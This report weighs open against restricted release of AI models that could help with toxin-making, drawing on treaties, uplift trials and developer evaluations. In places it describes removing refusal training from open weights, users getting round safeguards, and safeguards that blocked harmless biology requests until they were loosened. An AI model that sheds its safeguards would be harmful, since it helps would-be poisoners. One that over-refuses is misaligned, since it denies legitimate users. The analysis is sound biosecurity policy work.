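# Open release or restricted access for AI models that could help someone make dangerous toxins: the case on each side

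## Toxins, AI models and the ways a model can be released

A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes, or a laboratory copy of one. Examples include ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which comes from aquatic microorganisms and sometimes contaminates shellfish. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now answer chemistry and biology questions so well that some of their developers worry the models could help someone make toxins.

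That worry has led to a dispute over how to release the models. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter this open-weight model. Or the developer can offer a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's servers. The provider can then refuse requests, monitor use and ban accounts. Supporters of restriction think this control makes poisonings less likely. Supporters of open release think it does not fix the real weakness, poor controls on materials, and also keeps the public ignorant.

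### What a toxin is

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the international treaty against chemical weapons. According to its short guide, *Biotoxins* (2023), many hundreds of toxins are known and many more have yet to be identified. All are poisons made by living things, but they have little else in common. For example, saxitoxin is a small molecule and ricin is a large protein, and few laboratories have the skills to analyse both kinds.

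Synthetic chemical agents, such as nerve agents and mustard, come only from a laboratory or factory, so an investigator who finds one knows that somebody made it. An investigator who finds a toxin has to rule out natural exposure, and then legitimate medical or industrial use. An expert group whose findings the OPCW (2023) published emphasized this difference. The same ambiguity makes it harder to write rules for an AI model. Doctors, vets and food inspectors have ordinary reasons to ask about toxins, so a filter that blocks the whole subject blocks them too.

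The difference between toxins and contagious pathogens matters more for the dispute. Toxins cannot copy themselves or spread from person to person by infection, so the scale of an attack depends on how much toxin the attacker made and how well the attacker spread it. Contagious disease has no such limit. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) warns on its page *Biological Weapons Convention* that such a disease would cross borders and could spread rapidly around the world.

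Much of the public argument about AI and biology is about pandemics, and it needs adjusting before it applies to toxins. The worst outcome is less severe with toxins, which weakens the case for restriction. Making toxins also takes different skills. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites a test in which an OpenAI model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result is weak evidence about making a poison, and the same survey found that evaluators had paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. Toxin misuse is still a serious concern. The OPCW guide reports several cases in recent years, especially by people and groups outside any government.

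### Two treaties

Two treaties cover toxins. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 member states by UNODA's count. It covers "toxins whatever their origin or method of production", which includes those made in a laboratory as well as those found in nature. It forbids states to make or keep toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not list banned substances.

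The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers toxins. Its text, which the OPCW publishes, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and again the origin makes no difference. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, every such chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has an amount that fits that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also lists specific chemicals in schedules, and Schedule 1 names two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but the ban covers unlisted toxins too. When the OPCW's expert group picked nine toxins or toxin families that investigators should prepare for, seven were not on Schedule 1, and using any of those seven as a weapon would still break the treaty.

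Neither treaty mentions AI models, and lawyers could cite the biological one to argue for either open release or restricted access. Its members promise not to assist anyone in making these weapons, but also to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Both promises apply to a model that medical students and poisoners can use to learn toxicology.

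### From intent to harm

Someone who wants to poison people has to get through four broad stages: knowledge, materials, production and delivery. A model's effect therefore depends on which stage was holding attackers back.

A little arithmetic makes the point. Suppose that N people a year form the intent, and let k, m, p and d be the shares who get past knowledge, materials, production and delivery, each counted among those who passed the stage before. The expected number of successful attacks is

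N × k × m × p × d.

If nine in ten would find the knowledge without any model, k is 0.9. A model that raised k to 1 and changed nothing else would increase the number of attacks by about 11%. If only one in ten would find it, the same model could increase the number tenfold. These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but much of the dispute depends on whether people think k is high or low.

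The case for release weakens if a model helps at more than one stage, because the gains multiply. Doubling two of the shares in the calculation quadruples the number of attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that models can supply some tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually learn only in a laboratory. They also report the opposing view of some experts that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures remain serious obstacles for a novice. An OPCW advisory group judged in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It expected automated laboratories to reduce the need for human skill further, though these are still found mostly in advanced research settings. The group also saw defensive uses, including detecting chemicals and training inspectors.

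A model's uplift is how much it improves people's performance at a task. Researchers always measure uplift against a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Trials have so far given mixed results.

### The range of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with everything needed to rebuild them. Five levels are enough here, and they differ in how much the developer can still do after release.

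| Form of release | Refuse | See | Change | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everyone outside the company | All use, if the company logs its own staff | Anything | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted access | Anyone without approval, and chosen topics even for approved users | What identified users ask | Model, safeguards and list of users | Yes, for one user or for all |
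| General hosted access | Requests that the safeguards catch, and accounts that it bans | What account holders ask, though some may hide who they are | Model and safeguards, for everyone at once | Yes, but not the answers already given |
| Open weights | Nothing, once someone has a copy | Almost nothing | Only new versions, which users can ignore | No |
| Open weights with data and code | Nothing, once someone has a copy | Almost nothing | Only new versions, and others can now repeat the training | No |

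Safeguards here means the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider uses against misuse.

Even a model kept for internal use could be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could keep out the most capable attackers. A thief could use the model without the provider's monitoring and remove its safeguards.

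Recent releases by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate the middle of the range. At first, the company let only a handful of organisations use Mythos, its strongest class of model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Claude Fable 5, followed less than three months later, in June 2026, with safeguards against questions about sensitive biology. The less restricted Mythos 5 remained available only to selected partners. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, Anthropic also planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved biology researchers, and said it would keep all traffic to these models for 30 days.

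Anthropic then suspended access to both models for a time and later restored it. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after export controls were lifted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless requests. Virology and toxicology remained blocked.

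So a host can tighten access, loosen it or cut it off. These reports contain no information on how many would-be poisoners this stopped. The August change also means that the safeguards had been turning away many legitimate users for two months, a drawback that supporters of restriction have to take into account.

Developers lose all of these controls when they release a model's weights openly. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but users can remove that training far more easily when they hold the weights. Sites that host models can take a copy down, which deters casual users but does little about copies on private machines. Licences also offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used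 for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, that term implies that outsiders can inspect and rebuild the whole program, but most open-weight developers don't publish their training data and code. Publishing those as well gives researchers much more to study. It probably adds less to the risk of misuse than publishing the weights did, because few people could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model.

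A developer can move later from vetted access to general access to open weights, but it cannot undo the release of open weights. That is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, though waiting denies the model to everyone who could have used it in the meantime. Waiting also doesn't stop other developers from releasing similar models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to open.

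### The two arguments

The case for restriction runs as follows.

1. The model gives real uplift to people who want to make a toxin.
2. Restricting access stops those people or slows them down.
3. No equal substitute is freely available.
4. The harm that restriction averts outweighs what it costs everyone else.

The case for release has four premises of its own.

1. The model adds little to what people can already get.
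2. Controls on materials are a better checkpoint than controls on models.
3. Secrecy weakens defence and public understanding.
4. The benefits of open models are broad.

The case for restricting a model depends on several claims, all of which must be true. For example, if people can download an equally capable open-weight model, it hardly matters how much the restricted one would help someone make a toxin. The case for release rests on separate considerations, and it can survive losing one if the rest still outweigh the risk.

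The two sides often measure against different baselines, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Uplift is how much more a model helps someone than the internet does. The release side usually talks about marginal risk, which is the risk one more release adds to what is already available, including earlier open models. A model can give a novice a large uplift and still add almost no risk if an earlier open model gives the same help. The weakness of the marginal measure, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release being responsible.

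Checks on models could still be useful even if checks on materials are the better checkpoint. Checks on materials include synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA or RNA check orders and customers. A society can have both kinds of check, and restricting models loses its point only if checks on materials leave little danger or if the drawbacks of restriction outweigh the protection it adds. The claim that materials are the better checkpoint also needs separate evidence for toxins because, unlike nerve agents, they have natural sources.

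Open release has real benefits, but they are hard to weigh. Open models let people with little money adapt a system to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to a company. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before, though this measures activity more than benefit. In an open letter of July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned US policymakers that early restrictions would drive innovation abroad. The dispute is over the few models that might help someone make a toxin, since there is little to argue about with weaker ones.

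Often nobody can show whether a given model belongs among those few. Testing directly whether a model helps people make a weapon could break national law or one of the treaties, so researchers mostly use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. The decision to restrict a model therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice, which is a much lower bar than showing that they would. Developers who use that bar will restrict many models that turn out to be harmless, but if they wait for proof of danger, they may get it only after the weights are released.

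## Uplift and the human trials in biology

The case for restriction assumes that a model gives real uplift. Uplift is a comparison between people who have the model and similar people who don't, so nobody can check for it by examining the model alone. A claim such as "this model gives uplift in biology" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the people, the task or the baseline.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio:

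uplift = share who succeed with the model and the baseline tools ÷ share who succeed with the baseline tools alone

Suppose 100 history students have a day to write a plan for testing river water for a pollutant, using only the internet, and a chemist marks the plans. Ten students write a usable plan. In another group of 100, who also have a new model, 30 do. Each later row of the table changes one detail of this example.

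| What changes | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 3 times |
| The person: working chemists | 90 in 100 | 95 in 100 | 1.06 times |
| The task: carry out the test in a laboratory | 4 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 1.25 times |
| The model: one that is three years old | 10 in 100 | 12 in 100 | 1.2 times |
| The baseline: the internet plus a free model that is nearly as good | 27 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 1.1 times |

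Someone could accurately quote the first row to call the new model powerful or the last row to call it unimportant. The ratio can also mislead when success is rare. A model that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 has an uplift of three, even though 997 people in 1,000 still fail.

Evaluations differ in these ways. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document on a new model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with it), Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That baseline works well for estimating how much risk AI has added overall, but poorly for estimating how much releasing one more model in 2026 would add.

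### The studies of early 2024

The first well-known controlled studies tested planning on paper. In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people with varying expertise planned an attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

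*Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI reduced the refusal problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

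For a while these two studies were the best evidence that models added little to what people could already find on the internet. They are now mainly of historical interest, because later models are far more capable than the ones tested. Neither study put anyone in a laboratory, so even at the time they were weak evidence about whether a person could carry out a plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

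Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search engines.

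The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Their tasks together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though every material was harmless or low-risk. They had safety training but no lessons in technique, and had to work out for themselves which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

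The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models and five without completed all three. The other rows show results for the separate tasks, including two outside the core sequence.

| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
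| Accurate pipetting (preliminary) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA (additional) | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |

A P value here is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference, so the value of 0.759 for the main measure is no evidence of uplift. The cell culture result came closest to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and passed it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one low P value weaker evidence.

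The evidence that the models helped is stronger for partial progress than for finished tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. In a statistical analysis of how far people got, the probability that the models helped at all was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. So the models probably helped people start and get further, even though they didn't visibly help more people finish.

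The researchers also pooled the five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that the success rate with AI on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of their analysis, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between a moderate hindrance and a success rate more than two and a half times as high. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less trust than one chosen beforehand, though it agrees with the step-by-step results.

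### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, four in the group with models and five in the internet group. One more success in the group with models and one fewer in the internet group would have reversed the order. Given five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

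Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than they saw. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models, and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. They calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on its main measure, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

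Active Site, which ran the trial, reads it in much the same way. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that the models had no large effect, and adds that measuring a smaller effect would require a bigger sample. The trial doesn't prove that models don't help, but it does count against the more alarming forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, reports in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that the result surprised many experts.

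The same problem was worse in an earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten novices did a harmless exercise in getting bacteria to make a protein. Those with AI models tended to do better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with so few people only an enormous effect would have been. As in the larger trial, wrong answers from the models sometimes held people up.

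### Why written tests give a different answer

In the same month that the Boston results appeared, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding or design task, either with models or with only the internet.

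With models, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That made them about three and a half times as accurate, though they were still wrong most of the time. The headline finding that they were 4.16 times as accurate is based on an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of being right, not the share of right answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and ten novices are a small group to generalise from.

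These novices used roughly the same generation of models as the people in the Boston laboratory, so the age of the models can't explain the gap. The difference in tasks explains more of it. A written test gives novices a precise question, in technical language, that they can pass to the model. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and carry out the answer. The last step takes hands-on skill, and participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

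The baseline also differs, even though both studies call it "the internet". Growing cells is a routine procedure with plenty of instructions online, and participants had weeks to find them, whereas the written questions were chosen to be hard to look up. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the group with models lost its usual advantage, scoring 53% against 58% for the group without. An error in the instructions and some refusals also affected that task, so it is weak evidence alone, but it suggests that models help most when the necessary knowledge is hard to find.

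Both results can therefore be right. Of the four stages from intent to harm, Zhang and colleagues mostly measured knowledge, and Hong and colleagues measured a mixture of knowledge and production. Neither group measured whether a model helps someone get materials, because the Boston laboratory supplied them.

### Bad advice or lack of skill

People on the release side often read the Boston result as evidence that hands-on skill is the real barrier, and that a better chatbot wouldn't remove it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study done with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND, weakens that reading. It examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

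The reanalysis focused on the DNA task, which began with a purely computational step of choosing components and a method. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having asked for the right components. Only 12 of them finished, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many had asked for both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had a combination and method in their final attempt that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

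The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, and some of the others would surely have failed at the bench even with good advice, so 41% is best taken as an upper limit. Still, bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and better models can fix that part. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better.

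This is the most serious objection to relying on the 2025 trial today, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial needs repeating with current models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. Until someone does, we can only guess how much more these models would help in a laboratory. They would probably help more, but the forecasters who expected 27% of novices to finish in 2025 also had excellent test scores to go on, and their forecast was too high.

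### What developers have found

Developers test their newest models before release, so their trials are more up to date than academic ones, but the trials are small and the companies choose what to publish. Anthropic has published the most detail. Zhang and colleagues report that in its 2025 trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Maverick (2025), an open-weight model, mentions a trial with novices but gives no results.

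For later models, Anthropic recruited people with PhDs in biology but no background in weapons. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted how many critical failures each protocol contained out of 18 possible, any one of which would ruin the procedure. In the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet.

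The 2026 version compared 12 people who had Claude Mythos Preview, 10 who had Claude Opus 4.6 and six who had the internet alone. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview also gave a significant improvement over the internet alone. The best protocol any participant wrote still had two critical failures. Mythos Preview did about as well without a human partner, averaging 4.0 failures over five attempts.

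These numbers don't show steady progress, since the group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Each group also had about ten people, so a few strong or weak participants can shift the average. The comparison with the internet is more reliable than the ranking of the models. The system card acknowledges that there would be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

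Anthropic ran a second exercise in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to work and heavily dependent on the model's help. They also noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's bad idea without objecting. The exercise had no internet-only group, so it can show whether the plans were good but not how much the model improved them.

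The company's judgements have since become firmer. The system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5 concludes that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* similarly says that the public version could give a malicious actor capabilities that are unavailable elsewhere. Both claims rest on the company's own assessments and are much stronger than anything the public laboratory trials have shown.

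The tests for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, relied more on expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower.

In a defensive exercise, five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and someone skilled in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That suggests a good deal of uplift, but again there was no group without the model, and people are poor judges of what they could have done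 with other tools. In the Boston trial, the people without models became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them, while those who had models became less convinced.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* fairly criticises the evidence because so important a judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts. Only three rated the model on chemical weapons, and they disagreed widely. With panels this small, replacing one expert could change the conclusion in either direction.

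### Refusals

Safeguards complicate all of these results, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. The RAND participants lost time to refusals. Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos 5.1, and for several tests it reported scores from an earlier version trained without the usual refusals. Even that version sometimes declined to help or underperformed. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the developers' safety filters switched off.

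The version to test depends on how the model would be released. For a hosted model, a trial with the safeguards on fairly shows what an ordinary user would get, though a determined user might get round them. For an open-weight model, the trial should use a version with refusals removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. A reassuring result from a model that kept refusing is very weak evidence about the risk of publishing its weights.

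The safeguards may not have been much of an obstacle in the written tests anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Their conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse goes too far, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a student might ask. Their success doesn't show what would happen if someone openly asked for help with a weapon.

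### Novices or trained people

Most of the public argument is about novices, partly because there are so many of them and they have the most to learn. Experts who tested Mythos Preview reported that it helped most where they knew least, though one suspected it only seemed that way because people don't notice mistakes outside their own field.

That suspicion is the main reason to think trained people may gain more. They know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and already have some of the practical skill that a model can't supply. OpenAI's 2024 study suggested this, with larger gains for experts than for students. Anthropic saw something similar with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while those who didn't carried them into later work. When some of Anthropic's scientifically trained fellows tried to design a dangerous agent, they found they needed their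 expertise to get useful answers.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a hypothetical kind of bacteria. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models made things up, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Experts also have less room to improve. In Anthropic's tests, specialists could already devise largely feasible plans, so a model might save them time without making them much more likely to succeed.

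The ratio alone doesn't determine which group matters more. If a model triples the chance of success for 1,000 ill-intentioned novices from 0.1% to 0.3%, and raises it for 50 ill-intentioned specialists from 20% to 30%, it adds two successes among the novices and five among the specialists, although the novices' uplift ratio is twice as large. With a few thousand more novices, the model would add more successes among the novices than among the specialists. Nobody knows the real numbers, but vetted access gives the most capable models to trained people, who could be the group in which those models add more successful misuse.

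A laboratory trial of trained people would therefore help most. By mid-2026 nobody had published one, and none seems to have appeared since. Recruitment is one difficulty, because specialists are scarce and expensive, and they differ widely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* suggested that randomly dividing about 100 experts into groups would even out most of those differences, and that PhD students or postdoctoral researchers might be easier to find in such numbers. The suggestion seems right, and the trial wouldn't cost much compared with what companies spend on a new model.

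### Harmless substitutes and the law

No participant in these laboratory trials was asked to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate so that completing them all wouldn't produce anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the protocol, a biosafety committee was involved, and an outside advisory board considered the risks of publishing the paper before allowing it.

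Researchers have good legal reason to work this way. The two weapons treaties allow some defensive research, and a government laboratory could perhaps justify a tightly controlled study with small amounts. But a regulator or ethics board would be very unlikely to let dozens of untrained volunteers try to make a poison to see how many succeed. Even if one did, the results might be too sensitive to publish.

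The proxy tasks that researchers use instead can make a real attack look easier or harder than it would be. The Boston participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and a list of clear goals, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real equivalents. In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt, because participants couldn't ask anyone for help, study at home or continue past the eighth week. They were also working for an hourly wage and a bonus, whereas someone determined to cause harm might persist for much longer.

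The human trials measure the danger from toxins even less directly, because nearly all of them concern viruses, and a person can be good at working with viruses and hopeless at making toxins, or the reverse. If making a particular toxin takes fewer or easier steps than building a virus, a model's advice might be enough for someone who would have failed in the Boston trial. But more people could also manage those easier steps with the internet alone, so the uplift from the model would be smaller even though the danger was greater.

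## What is known about chemistry and toxins

Toxins belong partly to biology and partly to chemistry. Most research on the misuse of AI concerns viruses, so conclusions about toxins have to rely on that research or on a much smaller body of work on chemical weapons.

### Why biology is a poor stand-in

Building a virus requires genetic material and living cells to grow it in. Nerve agents are made from industrial chemicals, and governments control the trade in many of them. Toxins can come from plants, microorganisms or laboratories, so the materials needed to make them vary. The skills differ too, since virologists have to keep cells alive and free of contamination, while chemists have to control reactions without poisoning themselves. A model that gives good advice on one kind of work could therefore be useless for the other.

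In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, the anonymous blogger osint4cbrne points out that chemical weapons programmes have their own supply chains and leave their own traces in public records. Checks on DNA orders could help investigators spot an attempt to build a virus, but not a purchase of industrial chemicals.

Toxins differ from viruses most in the scale of harm, which affects what a trial should count as success. A virus that doesn't grow is harmless, so it made sense in the Boston trial to count only the people who produced a working virus as successful. But a crude toxin preparation could be useless against a crowd and still kill one person. A trial about toxins would therefore need at least two measures of success, and a model might have a large effect on one and none on the other.

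### One threshold for two fields

AI developers often treat chemical and biological risks together. osint4cbrne reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests to decide whether a model has reached the capability threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic also assessed the two risks together for Claude Mythos 5.1.

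There is a reasonable case for handling biology and chemistry together. Companies looked at biology first because a contagious disease could kill far more people than a poison. If models become dangerous in biology before chemistry, the joint approach is also cautious, because a worrying biology result triggers safeguards for both.

Using biology tests to judge chemistry risk fails if a model is more capable in chemistry than in biology. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60 points out of 100, and a new model would score 50 in biology and 70 in chemistry. If the company tests only biology, it will conclude that the model is safe to release. If it hosts the model, it can add safeguards when somebody notices the mistake, but if it has published the weights, it can't. Conversely, if a model scored 70 in biology and would score 50 in chemistry, the company would block chemistry questions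 unnecessarily.

osint4cbrne doesn't give an example of a real model whose abilities differ this much. The argument is a good reason to test chemistry separately, but it doesn't show that any company has missed a danger.

Testing a model separately for biological and chemical risks might still miss toxins, which are poisons that come from living things. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both cover toxins, but a company that divides its testing between a biology team and a chemistry team could easily assign them to neither. It could then test its model on viruses and nerve agents, find nothing alarming, and never check what the model can do with toxins.

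### What the chemical tests measure

Several public tests measure what models know about dangerous chemistry or how they respond to questions about it, and osint4cbrne reviews four of them.

| Test | What it contains | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry part | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons | The model can pick out correct answers |
| ChemBench | Questions that need chemical reasoning | The model is good at chemistry, most of it harmless |
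| ChemSafetyBench | More than 30,000 prompts about the properties of chemicals, their legal status and how to make them | The model knows the facts and handles risky requests properly |
| SOSBench | 3,000 prompts based on regulations in six scientific fields, including chemistry | The model responds safely to hazardous requests |

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and "proxy" is an important part of the name. Its authors wanted to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any, so they wrote questions about neighbouring subjects and removed the most sensitive ones. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

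s + (1 − s) ÷ 4.

osint4cbrne mentions a 2025 risk report that based its chemical danger line on the score of human experts, which was 43.3%. By this formula, the experts knew only about 24% of the answers. People can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, so the true share may be lower still. The likeliest explanation is that the questions cover many specialities and no expert knows them all. A model that has read a great deal will beat that score without being a better chemist than any of the experts.

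A high score on this multiple-choice test is weak evidence that anyone could use the model to make a weapon. The test supplies the question and includes the right answer among the options, so the model only has to choose. A poisoner would have to figure out what to ask and then do the practical work. The questions have also been public since 2024, so the answers may have been in newer models' training data.

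The written tests and the Boston trial showed that the gap between test scores and practical results can be large in biology, and nobody has given a good reason to expect a smaller one in chemistry.

A low score is more reassuring, since a model that can't recognise the right answer is unlikely to explain it to a novice, but this holds only if the model performed as well as it could. Tests that reward refusals are an even worse guide to the risk of open release, because a model can score very well on SOSBench by refusing, and users of open weights can remove those refusals.

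Chemistry lacks a controlled trial comparing how people perform with and without a model. osint4cbrne's review of chemical evaluations includes question sets and prompt sets but no such trial, and the uplift studies it mentions are biological. The closest evidence on toxins may be the very small Los Alamos trial, because many toxins are proteins and its participants were trying to make a harmless protein.

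### What the OPCW's advisers concluded

The most authoritative recent statement about AI and chemical weapons is the March 2026 report of the OPCW advisory group. The group's 15 members, from 14 countries, worked for a year and agreed the findings by consensus. They drew on published research and 26 presentations, ten of them by members of the group.

Chemists use AI tools to work backwards from a molecule they want to a series of steps that might produce it. The group's firmest conclusion about misuse is that these tools can lower the technical barriers to such planning and save time. It also listed the obstacles that have historically held back people who wanted to make highly toxic chemicals: hands-on skill, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. Better planning does not directly help with the last three.

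The group was more tentative about whether AI reduces the need for expertise overall. It used words such as "could" and "may", and didn't estimate how likely or how large such a reduction would be. Although the group works on chemical weapons, it relied repeatedly on a single 2025 article about AI and synthetic biology for the claim about skill. Its suggestions for testing and restricting chemical tools also draw on a paper about biological models.

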